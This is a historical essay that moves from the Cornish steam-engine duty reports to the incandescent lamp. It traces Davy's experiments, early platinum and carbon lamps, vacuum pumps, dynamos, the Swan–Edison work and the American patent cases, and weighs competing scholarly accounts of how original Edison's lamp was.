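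The fall in share exaggerates the change in Cornwall, because patenting grew so much elsewhere. Eight of the 14 patents in the first list date from the 31 years between 1781 and 1811, and six from the next 41 years. Cornish engineers therefore went from about one patent every four years to one every seven, a drop far smaller than tenfold.

Hostility to patents also limited the use of an efficient design. Sims patented a new compound engine in 1841, and the first one in Cornwall had the second-highest duty in the *Reporter*, but other engineers and mine owners mostly avoided the design because he had patented it.

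### Did sharing cause the gains?

Nuvolari writes that duty improved steadily "as a result of" the *Reporter*. The timing fits, but two well-known engineers, Trevithick and Woolf, introduced high-pressure engines at almost the same time. By 1817 the best of these had more than twice the average duty. In the simplified calculation above, adding high pressure and expansion to an engine that already has a condenser multiplies the work from each pound of steam by 2.6. A large part of the early gain therefore came from a new way of using steam, which Trevithick and Woolf had developed before they could have learned much from the *Reporter*.

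Mining investment may also have contributed to the rise in duty. Duty rose fastest while Cornish mining was expanding, and each new engine gave its designer a chance to try changes. Duty fell when mining declined after the 1850s. The mines were also reporting fewer engines by then, so the fall in duty could be due to less investment, less sharing or both.

The averages cover only the engines that mines chose to report. Nuvolari compares the *Reporter* with three surveys of the county's pumping engines:

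| Year | Engines in survey | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1834 | 105 | 52% |
| 1838 | 153 | 40% |
| 1864 | 253 | 13% |

Mines were more likely to report large engines, which burned the most coal and tended to have a higher duty. In 1834 the *Reporter* covered all four engines with cylinders of 90 inches or more, but only 36 per cent of those between 30 and 40 inches. The published average could therefore be much too high. If 40 per cent of engines were reported and averaged 50 million, while the rest had stayed at 28 million, the true average would have been only about 37 million. But selective reporting can't explain the rise in the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million.

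Some of the figures may have been reported dishonestly. The historian Bridget Howard suggests that Woolf was behind the *Reporter* and used it to promote his engines, and that Thomas and John Lean published separate reports from 1827 because Thomas was favouring Woolf. Nuvolari doubts this. The engines that John took with him had much the same duty before and after the split, and a *Reporter* biased towards Woolf would hardly have published a result in which his compound engine only tied in the 1825 trial. In any case, Dolcoath's accounts show a real saving. Its coal bill fell by 59 per cent between 1811 and 1823, to £4,590, although the mine had more steam machinery by then and coal was only slightly cheaper.

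By Pole's figures, the gap between the best engines and the average widened slightly, from a ratio of about 1.7 to about 2. It should have narrowed if sharing had mainly helped weaker engineers catch up. Old engines may have held down the average, since a mine could not cheaply rebuild its engine after every design improvement. But sharing seems to have helped the leading engineers at least as much as the others. Woolf, for example, adopted Grose's insulation.

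London provides the best comparison. Its waterworks needed pumping engines, and coal cost even more there than in Cornwall, so they had a strong reason to use high-pressure steam expansively. A London journal had even published extracts from the *Reporter* in the 1810s. Yet the city's waterworks did not install a high-pressure pumping engine until 1838, after the engineer Thomas Wicksteed had gone to Cornwall to study the engines and listed several features that London's engines lacked. Even then, the managers insisted on a penalty if the engine failed to average a duty of 90 million for a year. Expensive coal and published figures had not been enough to persuade them. Engineers in Cornwall could also visit one another's engines and see how they worked, which probably contributed more to the gains there than the printed tables did.

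## Davy's experiments and the lamps that failed before the 1870s

Newcomen's engine was useful from the start, so later engineers always had working machines to improve. The incandescent lamp took much longer to become useful. Humphry Davy made a strip of metal glow with a battery in about 1802, but nobody turned this into a lamp worth buying for some 70 years. Metal filaments melted, carbon ones burned away or blackened the glass, and batteries made the current too expensive.

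### Davy's two lights

Davy's experiments depended on the battery, which the Italian physicist Alessandro Volta announced in 1800. Older machines made electricity by friction, but far too little to keep anything hot. Volta stacked silver and zinc discs with wet cloth between them and got a continuous current.

At the Royal Institution in London, Davy had a battery of 200 pairs of plates. *Tracking Down the Origin of Arc Plasma Science. II. Early Continuous Discharges* (Anders, 2003) quotes his 1802 report, in which thin slips of platinum became white-hot and melted, while steel wire, tin and zinc caught fire. *History of Electric Light* (Schroeder, 1923) says Davy also showed that platinum could glow for some time without oxidizing, which made it the obvious metal for a lamp.

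By 1800 Davy had noticed that charcoal sparked brightly when it completed a circuit. A small battery couldn't keep the light going because its internal resistance limited the current. In 1808 subscribers paid for a battery of 2,000 pairs. Davy used it to produce a brilliant arch of light, which he called an arc, between two sticks of charcoal that he touched together and then drew about three inches apart. Histories date the arc anywhere from 1800 to 1821, partly because some count the early sparks. Anders dates the public demonstrations from 1809. The charcoal burned away quickly in air, so Davy repeated the experiment inside a glass globe, according to Scientific American Supplement's *The First Experiments With The Electric Light*.

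Schroeder gives an estimate of six dollars a minute for the current. By Anders's figures, 2,000 cells in series would supply about 1,700 volts with nothing connected to them, while an arc needs around 30. Even if Davy's long arc needed several times that, most of the energy from the dissolving zinc was wasted heating the battery.

The arc lamp developed from Davy's charcoal sticks. In the 1840s inventors replaced the charcoal with harder carbon and added mechanisms to control the gap. Two arc lamps lit a Paris street in 1848, but the trial ended after a few weeks because the batteries cost too much. By the late 1870s arc lamps lit several of the city's boulevards. A standard American arc lamp averaged 575 candlepower (one candlepower is roughly the light of one candle), more than 45 times as much as one of Edison's first commercial lamps. Edison's lamps, and the tungsten lamps that replaced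 them, work on the same principle as Davy's glowing platinum strip.

### Why a filament has to be so hot

A solid at 1,800 kelvin (about 1,530 °C) glows brightly, but nearly all of its radiation is invisible infrared. Further heating increases the visible part much faster than the total. For an ideal radiator, the total rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so heating it from 1,800 to 2,100 K multiplies the total by (2,100 ÷ 1,800)^4, or about 1.9.

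Radiation at a single visible wavelength rises much more steeply with temperature. By Planck's law, it is very nearly proportional to e^(−14,388/λT), where λ is the wavelength in micrometres and T is the temperature in kelvin. For orange light of 0.6 micrometres, the exponent is −13.3 at 1,800 K and −11.4 at 2,100 K, so the radiation increases by a factor of e^1.9, or about 6.7.

| Temperature (K) | Total radiation (1,800 K = 1) | Orange light (1,800 K = 1) | Orange light per watt (1,800 K = 1) |
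|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1,800 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,100 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 2,400 | 3.2 | 28 | 8.8 |

In a good vacuum, a filament loses heat almost entirely by radiation, so it radiates nearly as much power as it draws. A filament at 2,100 K therefore needs nearly twice the power of the same filament at 1,800 K, but gives 3.6 times as much orange light per watt.

Platinum does not burn, but it melts at 2,041 K, and running it close to that temperature is risky. A wire at 1,950 K needs only about 20 per cent more power to reach its melting point, which a 10 per cent rise in current is enough to supply.

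Carbon is cheap and stays solid above 3,500 K, but it burns in air when hot. A globe holding 100 cubic centimetres of air contains enough oxygen to burn at least 10 milligrams of carbon, while a carbon thread 10 centimetres long and a fifth of a millimetre thick weighs only about 5. Pumping out 99 per cent of the air cuts the possible loss to a few per cent of the thread. But the thread burns unevenly, because wherever it gets thinner it gets hotter and wears away faster. More gas also enters the globe after pumping, because hot carbon releases gas trapped inside it and cemented joints leak. A thick carbon rod lasts longer than a thread but needs a much larger current.

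### Platinum, charcoal and graphite

The earliest lamp in some histories is a platinum coil in an evacuated glass tube. The University of Houston attributes it to a French inventor called de La Rue, in 1820. This is probably a mistake, because the lamp is usually credited to the British scientist Warren De la Rue, who was five in 1820. Other accounts date his lamp to about 1840. Schroeder doesn't mention the lamp. The design was sensible, since a wire needs less current to stay hot when there is no air to cool it. But platinum was expensive, and a vacuum does not stop it melting.

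There is better evidence for these lamps:

| Date | Inventor | Glowing part | Enclosure | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | William Grove | Platinum coil | Tumbler upside down in a dish of water | Dim unless close to melting; cost of current |
| 1841 | Frederick De Moleyns | Powdered charcoal | Globe emptied with a hand pump | Glass blackened |
| 1845 | J. W. Starr | Carbon rod | Vacuum above mercury | Glass blackened |
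| About 1860 | Joseph Swan | Strip of carbonized paper | Partly evacuated bulb | Strip soon failed |
| 1872 | Alexander Lodygin | V-shaped piece of graphite | Nitrogen | Short life; running cost |

Grove, an English judge and scientist, lit the Royal Institution's auditorium with his lamps during one of his lectures. The tumbler kept draughts off the wire, but the air inside still cooled it, so the wire needed a large current. Schroeder puts the cost of the electricity at several hundred dollars a kilowatt-hour, and a kilowatt-hour runs a 10-watt lamp for 100 hours.

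De Moleyns's British patent was the first for an incandescent lamp. He expected some of the charcoal to burn away, so he kept more in a tube above, ready to fall into place. But the hot charcoal also evaporated and soon coated the inside of the globe.

Starr, an American, made a vacuum without an air pump. He fixed a carbon rod in the top of a glass tube more than 30 inches long, filled the tube with mercury and put the lower end in a vessel of mercury. As in Torricelli's barometer, the mercury sank until the column was about 30 inches high, the most that air pressure can support, and left a vacuum around the rod. The vacuum was probably better than a hand pump could produce, but any gas that came out of the hot carbon stayed in the tube, and the glass blackened very quickly. Starr exhibited several of these lamps in London. He died in 1846, aged 25, on the voyage home.

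Other inventors made smaller changes. In 1848 the Englishman W. E. Staite used an alloy of platinum and iridium, which melts at a slightly higher temperature than pure platinum. In 1852 M. J. Roberts patented a lamp with a stopcock, so that the owner could replace the graphite rod and pump the air out again. The American Moses Farmer lit his parlour in 1859 with platinum strips narrower at the ends. The clamps there conducted heat away, but the extra resistance of the narrow ends made up for the loss, so the strips glowed more evenly. These improvements left the problems of melting, poor vacuum and expensive batteries largely unsolved.

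Swan, a chemist in Newcastle, began working with carbonized paper in about 1850. By 1860 he had a working lamp, but its filament did not last long enough for practical use, according to MadeHow's *Hermann Johann Philipp Sprengel Biography (1834-1906)*. He lacked a good vacuum and an adequate source of current, and did not return to the problem until the mid-1870s, when he began work on his successful lamp.

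Lodygin used nitrogen because carbon doesn't burn in it. He lit the Admiralty dockyard in St Petersburg with about 200 lamps, and the Russian Academy of Sciences gave him a prize of 50,000 roubles. But each lamp lasted only about 12 hours. If the dockyard had used them all for six hours a night, it would have replaced about 100 a day. Nitrogen also carries heat away from the graphite, so the lamp needed more current than it would have in a vacuum. In 1875 another Russian, Kosloff, put several graphite rods in one lamp, with a device that switched to a fresh rod when one failed, so the lamp could go longer before being replaced even though each rod lasted no longer than before.

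### A better pump

Physicists and chemists who wanted a vacuum for their research did much of the work on better pumps. In 1855 Heinrich Geissler, a glassblower in Bonn, built a pump with a mercury piston for the physicist Julius Plücker, who was studying electric discharges in thin gas. The pump could reduce the pressure to about 1/7,600 of an atmosphere.

Hermann Sprengel, a German chemist working in London, introduced a simpler and better pump in 1865. Chemistry World's *It has long been said that nature abhors a vacuum* describes how it works. Mercury runs from a reservoir, past a side branch connected to the vessel being emptied, and falls in drops down a narrow tube. Each drop traps a little air and carries it away. When almost no air is left to cushion the drops, they make a steady knocking sound. Sprengel's early pumps could empty a half-litre vessel in 20 minutes.

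The pump also needed little or no supervision, which was just as important for a carbon lamp. It could run for hours while the carbon was hot, removing gas as the carbon released it. The chemist William Crookes was one of its first users, and according to MadeHow, Swan learned of the pump through Crookes's work.

Sprengel was not trying to make a lamp, but Swan was, and in August 1863 Swan had presented his own pump, which also trapped air with falling mercury. So the vacuum did not come entirely from people outside lamp research. Swan might have developed his pump further if Sprengel's had not appeared.

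### Current from coal instead of zinc

The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, began as pure research. In October 1831 Michael Faraday, Davy's former assistant, found that moving a magnet in and out of a coil of wire produced a current in the coil. Eleven days later he got a current by turning a copper disc between the poles of a magnet. Faraday did not develop the machine further. The Frenchman Hippolyte Pixii built a dynamo with a rotating magnet in 1832, but for years dynamos gave much less current than large batteries.

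The permanent magnets were one weakness. Electromagnets can be much stronger, but they need a current. In 1866 and early 1867 Charles Wheatstone, Werner Siemens and S. A. Varley each announced or sought to patent a dynamo that supplied this current itself. The iron in an electromagnet keeps a little magnetism when the current is off. As the machine starts to turn, this magnetism produces a weak current, which flows through the electromagnet and strengthens it. The stronger magnet produces more current, and the process repeats until the machine reaches full strength. In 1870 the Frenchman Zénobe Gramme patented a dynamo with its coils joined in a continuous ring. His machines went into commercial use, although they turned no more than half of the mechanical work into electricity.

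Even an inefficient dynamo could make current much more cheaply than a battery, because a steam engine drove it by burning coal, while a battery consumed zinc. A cell that gives one volt dissolves at least 1.2 kilograms of zinc for each kilowatt-hour. A steam engine that turns 5 per cent of the coal's heat into work, driving a dynamo that is 50 per cent efficient, burns about 4.5 kilograms of coal for the same output. But zinc cost many times as much per kilogram as coal, and the battery also used up acid.

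Lighting influenced the later dynamos more than it influenced Faraday's. In 1850 Nollet, a physics professor in Brussels, designed a dynamo to make hydrogen for gas lighting by splitting water. The company that planned to sell the gas failed, and its successor used the machine to power an arc lamp. In 1862 one of these dynamos powered the lamp in Dungeness lighthouse, on the south coast of England. Schroeder calls this the first commercial installation of an electric light. By the early 1870s arc lamps were an important market for dynamos. The makers of incandescent lamps therefore benefited from a machine that people had improved partly to power the rival arc lamp.

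### Did the inventors know of one another?

Lemley describes Edison's lamp as one step in a long chain of improvements. That description is accurate only if later inventors learned from earlier ones, and not all of them did.

The clearest break in this line of invention is the work of Vasilii Petrov, a professor in St Petersburg. In 1802, several years before Davy, he connected 4,200 copper and zinc discs and produced a continuous arc between pieces of charcoal. He wrote that it could light a dark room, and Vanýsek, in *Acheson, Silicon Carbide, and the Electric Arc*, adds that he suggested using it for welding. But Petrov published only in Russian, and Anders says his work lay forgotten for about a century. Davy did not know of it, and it had no known influence on later lamps.

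Even published inventions could be forgotten. In the 1850s two Frenchmen, Joseph Lacassagne and Henry Thiers, invented a way to keep an arc at the right length using two opposing electromagnets. Schroeder thinks people had forgotten it by the time another French inventor, Lontin, applied the same principle about 20 years later.

Some of the lamp-makers did know about earlier work. According to biographies of Swan, he heard Staite lecture on electric light in the 1840s and read about Starr's lamp. Schroeder writes that Edison began in 1878 by repeating other people's experiments and confirming that they failed. This at first misled him into thinking carbon was hopeless, so he turned to platinum. The earlier carbon lamps had failed largely because they lacked a good vacuum, but an inventor who knew only that they had failed could easily blame the carbon.

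The lamps don't form a series of measured improvements like the one from Newcomen's engine to the Cornish engine. There are few figures for how long they lasted or how much light they gave, so it is hard to say whether the lamps of the 1850s were better than Grove's. Several may have been fresh attempts at an idea that would occur to almost anyone with a large battery. Davy wrote in 1802 that only a few of his experiments had "any claim to originality". It is much easier to show what the later lamp-makers owed to Volta, Sprengel and Faraday, because the lamp-makers used batteries, mercury pumps and dynamos.

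## Swan, Edison and the carbon lamp

By 1878 a lamp-maker could buy a workable dynamo and copy Sprengel's mercury pump, and at least five inventors or teams were trying to make an incandescent lamp. Joseph Swan, in Newcastle, was the first of them to show the public a carbon lamp glowing in a vacuum, early in 1879. Later that year, Thomas Edison's team at Menlo Park, New Jersey, made a carbon lamp with a much higher resistance, so it needed far less copper wiring. American courts upheld Edison's patent, but scholars still disagree about how original his lamp was.

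### Edison's rivals

William Sawyer, a former telegraph operator and journalist, formed a partnership with the lawyer Albon Man in January 1878. Their lamp had a carbon rod, with a resistance of about one ohm, inside a glass globe filled with nitrogen. A clamp held the globe to its stopper so that the owner could replace the rod, but air could leak in at the joint.

Sawyer and Man exhibited their lamps publicly on 29 October 1878, according to Pope's *Evolution of the Electric Incandescent Lamp* (1889). Pope, an electrical engineer and former business partner of Edison, favoured Sawyer and Man, but his chronology is detailed and useful. It is less clear how long their lamps lasted. Howells and Katznelson say they lasted a few hours. In a later lawsuit, *Consolidated Electric Light Co. v. McKeesport Light Co* (1889), the inventors and other witnesses testified that some had burned for days,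 weeks or months, but the judge, Bradley, called the evidence about what they had achieved "contradictory and suspicious". Their company didn't install lamps commercially until October 1883.

Swan had gone back to his lamp in the mid-1870s, with help from Charles Stearn, an expert on vacuum pumps. He sealed a thin carbon rod in a glass bulb with nearly all the air pumped out. He presented the lamp to the Newcastle Chemical Society on 18 December 1878, but it had already failed in his laboratory after a few minutes because he had given it too much current. He showed one alight on 17 January 1879 and repeated the demonstration for more than 700 people on 3 February. These early lamps burned long enough for a lecture, but they had a short life and a low resistance.

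In October 1878 the English inventor St George Lane-Fox filed a preliminary description of a high-resistance lamp for use in parallel circuits, in which each lamp draws its own current from the mains. To light a whole town, he planned to supply many such lamps from a central station, through conductors laid out like gas mains. But his patent of May 1879 still relied on metal burners, including one of platinum-iridium alloy.

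Hiram Maxim, an American later famous for his machine gun, invented a platinum lamp with a temperature regulator in November 1877. He then turned to carbonized paper. The United States Electric Lighting Company, where he worked, started its first incandescent installation in New York in November 1880, almost a year after newspapers had described Edison's carbon lamp.

### Edison's year with platinum

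In September 1878 Edison visited a Connecticut workshop to see arc lamps of 4,000 candlepower each. He noticed that nobody had yet divided the light into units small enough for a house. Within days he announced that he could do it, with a platinum coil and a regulator that diverted the current when the coil neared melting. The historian Paul Israel explains in Constituting America's *November 4, 1879* that Edison had spent years designing telegraph equipment, and his regulators worked much like its switches.

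The announcement caused a panic in gas shares in London, and J. P. Morgan was among the investors who backed a new Edison company. But the lamps flickered, melted or gave too little light. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, a history based on the laboratory's records, says Edison had made little effort until then to study earlier lamps. He then hired a physicist, Francis Upton, and the team began reading old patents and examining their rivals' work.

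On 28 November 1878 Edison's assistant Charles Batchelor made notes on the Sawyer and Man lamp, which *Scientific American* had just described. He wrote in *Notebook Entry* that lamps of such low resistance "would want enormous large conductors", and that their switch would draw the same current whether or not the lamp was in use. Invention & Technology dates the decision to use a high-resistance burner to about this time, and says it came from looking at the heavy currents that rival systems needed. Israel's account suggests that Edison had the idea a little earlier. By either date, Lane-Fox had already written down the same principle in England.

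Platinum was a poor material for such a burner. A short piece has little resistance, so the team had to wind long, very thin wires, which broke when hot. Early in 1879 Edison examined heated wires under a microscope and concluded that gas in the metal was damaging them. He began heating the wires in a vacuum to drive the gas out, and hired a glassblower to improve the pumps. By the end of the summer he no longer needed the regulators, but the lamps were still expensive, and those with high resistance failed quickly.

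In October 1879 the team returned to carbon, which Edison had publicly rejected the previous November. The laboratory was already making buttons of lampblack, a fine soot, for Edison's telephone. Israel thinks Edison tried carbon again when he realized that lampblack could be rolled into a wire and coiled like platinum. The coils kept breaking, so the team tried other shapes. Upton's *Technical Note* of 19–21 October records a carbon stick half an inch long that gave a very good light but melted its platinum connecting wires.

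A charred cotton thread worked better. Upton's *Technical Note* of 22 October describes a thread lamp that gave about four candlepower steadily for two or three hours, until its resistance seemed to concentrate in one spot. Constituting America reports that another burned for 14½ hours with a resistance of about 100 ohms. The laboratory's records contain no lamp that burned for 40 hours, though NPS History repeats the popular story that a single such lamp opened a new age. Israel says Edison treated the thread as the start of a new line of experiments.

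Edison applied for a patent on 4 November. His team then found that stiff card made more reliable filaments than thread. On New Year's Eve, 11 months after Swan's lectures, hundreds of people came to Menlo Park to see lamps with card filaments lit.

Edison needed another year to make a lamp he could sell. He tested many plant materials, including 30 or 40 kinds of wood, whose large cells left a weak, porous carbon. A strip of bamboo from the edge of a palm-leaf fan did surprisingly well, because its fibres are nearly parallel and leave an even carbon. A man Edison sent to Japan and China posted back about 40 kinds of bamboo for testing. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, the laboratory compared lamps by lighting them in groups of about 100 and running them hotter than normal, so that they wore out in about a day.

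| Lamp | Burner | Inside the bulb | Resistance | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer and Man, shown October 1878 | Carbon rod | Nitrogen | About 1 ohm | Disputed |
| Swan, shown alight January 1879 | Thin carbon rod | High vacuum | Low | Short |
| Lane-Fox, patented May 1879 | Metal strip or wire | Nitrogen in some versions | High | Unknown |
| Edison, tested October 1879 | Cotton thread | High vacuum | About 100 ohms | 14½ hours |
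| Maxim, installed November 1880 | Carbonized paper | High vacuum | Unknown | Unknown |
| Edison, made for sale from November 1880 | Bamboo | High vacuum | Over 100 ohms | Hundreds of hours |

### Driving the gas out of the carbon

If a lamp-maker sealed the bulb while the carbon was cold, the gas trapped in the carbon came out as soon as somebody lit the lamp.

Very little gas is enough to spoil the vacuum. Edison's patent describes a bulb at a millionth of atmospheric pressure. The gas left in a 100-cubic-centimetre bulb would then fill only a tenth of a cubic millimetre at ordinary pressure. A carbon thread 10 centimetres long and a fifth of a millimetre thick has a volume of about 3 cubic millimetres. If the thread released its own volume of gas, measured at ordinary pressure, the pressure in the bulb would rise about thirtyfold.

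The solution was to pass a current through the carbon while the pump was still running, and seal the bulb only after the gas had gone. Sawyer and Man came close. They heated their carbon while nitrogen flowed through the globe, and explained in patents of 1878 and 1879 that oxygen in the carbon would otherwise consume it, but they then sealed the lamp with nitrogen inside. Edison learned from his work on platinum to drive out the gas, and Swan patented the same treatment for carbon in January 1880.

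Edison's carbon-lamp patent did not mention heating the carbon while the lamp was on the vacuum pump. A rival company later argued that the patent was invalid because nobody could make a working lamp from it alone. A witness, Howell, replied that he had followed Edison's directions, using only methods known in 1879, and that his lamps had lasted 600 hours. Howell had heated the carbon on the pump. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this in *Edison Electric Light Co. v. United States Electric Lighting Co.* (1892). It reasoned that a skilled lamp-maker would have known to do so from Edison's earlier platinum patent and from the patents of Sawyer and Man, so Edison's patent survived partly because his rivals had published what they knew.

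Edison was also wrong about why the vacuum helped. He thought that even an inert gas wore the carbon away by rushing over its surface, which he called "air-washing". A pure inert gas actually slows the evaporation of a hot filament, although it also cools the filament. Edison's theory still led him to the right remedy, because the nitrogen available then was impure and a high vacuum removed the impurities along with the rest of the gas.

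### Why the resistance had to be high

A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 100 ohms runs at 100 volts and draws 1 ampere. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm runs at 10 volts and draws 10 amperes, and at ten times the current the same wires lose 100 times as much power.

Suppose a generator supplies 100 such lamps in a building 100 metres away, and the owner will accept losing 1,000 watts in the wires, a tenth of what the lamps use.

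| | 100-ohm lamps | 1-ohm lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Total current | 100 amperes | 1,000 amperes |
| Highest acceptable resistance of the wires | 0.1 ohm | 0.001 ohm |
| Diameter of each copper wire | 6.6 mm | 66 mm |
| Copper needed | About 60 kg | About 6 tonnes |

Connecting the lamps in series, one after another on a single loop, would also solve the problem. The same 10 amperes would pass through all 100 low-resistance lamps. But the generator would have to supply 1,000 volts, and if one lamp failed, all of them would go out unless each had a device to carry the current around it. Customers who were used to gas expected to light and put out each lamp separately, so Edison wanted parallel circuits.

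A high-resistance filament has to be long and thin. At a given temperature, the power a filament radiates depends on its surface area, which is proportional to its length times its diameter. If you make the filament twice as long and half as thick, its surface area and light output stay the same. But its resistance rises eightfold, because it is twice as long and has a quarter of the cross-section. To go from 1 ohm to 100 with the same material and surface area, the filament must be about 4.6 times as long and thinner by the same factor.

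Such a filament also contains less than a quarter as much carbon, so it can lose less before it breaks. High resistance would therefore have seemed a bad idea to anyone who thought carbon inevitably wore away, and Edison needed a better vacuum than his rivals did to make it work.

Resistance also depended on the material. Carbon has 200 to 400 times the resistance of platinum of the same shape, and porous carbon has more than dense carbon. Upton's half-inch stick was 0.020 inches thick and measured 4 ohms cold. Based on dimensions alone, a one-inch thread half as thick would have measured 32 ohms, but Upton expected about 100. The carbon in the thread probably had about three times the resistance of the carbon in the stick, unless the thread also shrank as it charred. Sawyer and Man, by contrast, heated their carbon in a liquid hydrocarbon to make it harder and denser, which lowered its resistance.

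These figures also depend on temperature. The resistance of Upton's stick fell from 4 ohms when cold to 2.3 ohms when glowing, so a lamp that measured 100 ohms cold may have had little more than half that resistance when lit.

High resistance also made it easier to keep the air out. Platinum expands with heat by almost the same amount as glass, so a glassblower can melt glass around a platinum wire and get a lasting seal. But a thick wire carrying a large current gets hot and may crack the glass. Edison's filament needed so little current that he could use fine wires and make the bulb in one piece, with no clamp or cement.

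### From a lamp to a supply system

The high-resistance lamp worked best with a generator that had little resistance in its own coils. Arc lamps usually ran in series on a steady current, but lamps in parallel need a steady voltage while the current rises and falls as people switch them on and off. Resistance in the generator's coils lowers the voltage as the current rises. If a generator produces 100 volts and has an internal resistance of half an ohm, a single 100-ohm lamp gets 99.5 volts, but each of 100 lamps gets only 67. With an internal resistance of 0.02 ohms, the voltage stays above 98.

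Edison first assumed he could use an arc-lighting dynamo, but he changed his mind after tests, and his team had designed its own by May 1879. Invention & Technology may be too generous in calling it the most efficient in the world, because the British engineer William Preece told Parliament that same month that the Siemens dynamo already turned 90 per cent of mechanical energy into current. The important advance in Edison's dynamo was probably that it suited his lamps.

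The company also needed a way to charge customers for what they used. Because the voltage was steady, a meter only had to record current over time. Edison's meter sent a small, fixed share of the customer's current through a solution between two metal plates. The current moved metal from one plate to the other, and an employee weighed the plates to work out the bill.

Sawyer planned such a system before Edison did. In 1877 he applied for patents on supplying houses with electricity from a central generator, "the same as gas or water", and on connecting lamps in parallel. In 1878 he and Man patented mains that became thinner farther from the generator, where they carried less current, and Sawyer applied for a patent on a meter 17 months before Edison did. Israel therefore goes too far in saying that Edison was "virtually alone" in understanding economical distribution, if he means the ideas.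 Sawyer lacked a suitable lamp for his mains, and Lane-Fox didn't find a durable burner, though he described the electrical properties a lamp needed.

Edison had far more money to turn the ideas into equipment. During 1880 his staff grew from about 12 or 15 to as many as 60, who worked separately on the generator, meter, fuses, sockets, underground conductors and lamp. His first commercial installation outside the laboratory was on the steamship *Columbia*, where his lamps went into service in May 1880. By the spring of 1881, when manufacturing was under way, he had spent over $200,000 on research and development. The first central station in New York cost another $500,000 and opened on 4 September 1882.

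### Swan's later lamps and the merger

Swan improved his lamp quickly after 1879. In November 1880 he patented a filament of cotton thread treated with acid to make it smooth and dense. The next month he installed lamps at Cragside, the house of the industrialist William Armstrong. In 1881 he supplied about 1,200 lamps for the Savoy Theatre in London, which had an 88-kilowatt generator, or about 74 watts per lamp. The generator could not power the whole theatre at first, so gas lit the stage until late December.

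In 1881 Swan also found a way to make filaments without relying on a plant's natural fibres. He dissolved nitrocellulose, a chemically treated form of cotton, and squeezed it through a small hole to form a thread. Bamboo varies from strip to strip, but this thread has an even thickness, so it is less likely to develop a hot spot.

In 1883 the British companies of Swan and Edison merged to form the Edison and Swan United Electric Light Company, known as Ediswan. It used Swan's cellulose filaments, while Edison's company continued with bamboo elsewhere. Inventing Europe, an online museum collection, points out that both men's 1879 lamps were obsolete by then.

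Accounts of the merger between Edison's and Swan's companies in England usually say that Edison's side began proceedings and the companies settled before trial. Lemley writes instead that Swan sued Edison and won, which forced Edison to merge. This is probably wrong, since Lemley cites no judgment, only a 1946 book by Swan's son Kenneth. Swan also had no patent on the basic lamp to enforce, because he had shown it without patenting it, while Edison applied for a British patent on the carbon filament in November 1879.

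Swan had a strong defence. He had lectured publicly on his lamp in early 1879, before Edison's British application, and could have argued that Edison's lamp was not new. If he had succeeded, anyone could have made carbon lamps, and both companies would have lost. Merging let them share Edison's patent instead of disputing its validity. The merged company, Ediswan, later sued other British lamp-makers under that patent, and its lawyers had to argue that Swan's early carbon rod was not a filament.

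### The American lawsuits

The main American cases concerned two different patents. In the first, Edison's company sued Maxim's former employer, the United States Electric Lighting Company, for infringing the patent of November 1879. That patent makes four claims:

1. A high-resistance carbon filament, made by the methods described and joined to metal wires.
2. A carbon filament in an airless bulb made entirely of glass, with the wires passing through the glass.
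3. A coiled filament, so that only part of its surface radiates light.
4. A method of attaching the platinum wires to the filament and charring them together.

The defendant did not coil its filaments, and it attached the wires with clamps, so the case depended on the second claim. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for Edison in 1891, and the Second Circuit upheld the decision in 1892. The defendant argued that replacing platinum with carbon was obvious. The appeals judges replied that earlier inventors had seen carbon disintegrate and were looking elsewhere. Sawyer and Man were skilled lamp-makers who knew how to drive the gas out, yet they chose nitrogen over a vacuum.

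The company also argued that the improvement was merely a matter of degree. The judges agreed that Edison had only made carbon last longer, but thought that the increase from one hour to hundreds had turned failure into success.

They refused to limit the second claim to lamps of at least 100 ohms. It covered any thread-like carbon in a sufficiently good vacuum, so rivals could not avoid the patent just by lowering the resistance a little. But after the victory, Edison's American patent had only about two more years to run. American law at the time ended a patent when an earlier foreign patent on the same invention expired, and his Canadian patent ran for 15 years from November 1879.

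In the second case, the owners of a Sawyer and Man patent sued a company that used Edison's lamps. Sawyer and Man had applied for the patent in January 1880, after newspapers described Edison's carbon lamp, and received it in 1885. Its broadest claims covered every lamp filament made from fibrous or textile material, which would include Edison's bamboo. Bradley rejected these claims in 1889. He found that the original application was about the arched shape of the carbon, and that Sawyer and Man had changed it to focus on the material only after learning that arches were not new.

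The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result in 1895, in *The Incandescent Lamp Patent*, but for a different reason. Sawyer and Man had used carbonized paper and wood, then claimed all fibrous materials. Edison's tests had shown that hardly any plant fibres made good filaments, so being fibrous did not make a material suitable. A reader of the patent would still have had to find the good ones by experiment. If the claims had stood, the patent would have blocked everyone else from using the ones they found.

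The Supreme Court left Sawyer and Man's claim to carbonized paper standing, though the Edison lamps in the case didn't use paper. It also declined to decide who had been first. The Patent Office had already decided that question for the paper filament, awarding priority to Sawyer and Man in 1883.

### How original was Edison's lamp?

Lemley describes Edison's contribution as the discovery that a certain species of bamboo worked better than Sawyer and Man's carbonized paper, and calls Edison's lamp one incremental step in a long chain. But the bamboo discovery was not part of what Edison patented. None of the patent's four claims mentions bamboo, and he chose it only after receiving the patent. Bamboo features heavily in the Supreme Court opinion Lemley cites because that case was about who could use plant fibres.

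Howells and Katznelson point out that Lemley cites this case without saying that Sawyer and Man's side lost. They argue that Edison's lamp made electric lighting economic after three decades of failure, and that nobody else invented the same thing at about the same time. Lemley objects in *Lemley Responds* that they ignore Swan.

The patent makes it possible to check which parts were new in October 1879.

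| Part of Edison's lamp | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Carbon burner | Starr, Swan, Sawyer and Man, and others |
| High vacuum | Crookes in research; Swan in a carbon lamp |
| All-glass bulb with wires sealed through it | Geissler and Crookes in research tubes; Edison's platinum lamp |
| High resistance for parallel circuits | Lane-Fox's and Edison's metal burners |
| Carbon as thin as thread in a high vacuum | None that the American courts found |

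Only the last row and the method of attaching the wires were new. The American courts had little reason to consider Swan's lectures, because American law then counted foreign patents and publications against a new patent, but not foreign demonstrations. Swan's lamp of early 1879 is the closest to Edison's, and Howells and Katznelson are wrong to dismiss the possibility of a rival so completely. Swan had already combined carbon with a high vacuum, which the appeals judges treated as the step that skilled lamp-makers would not have taken.

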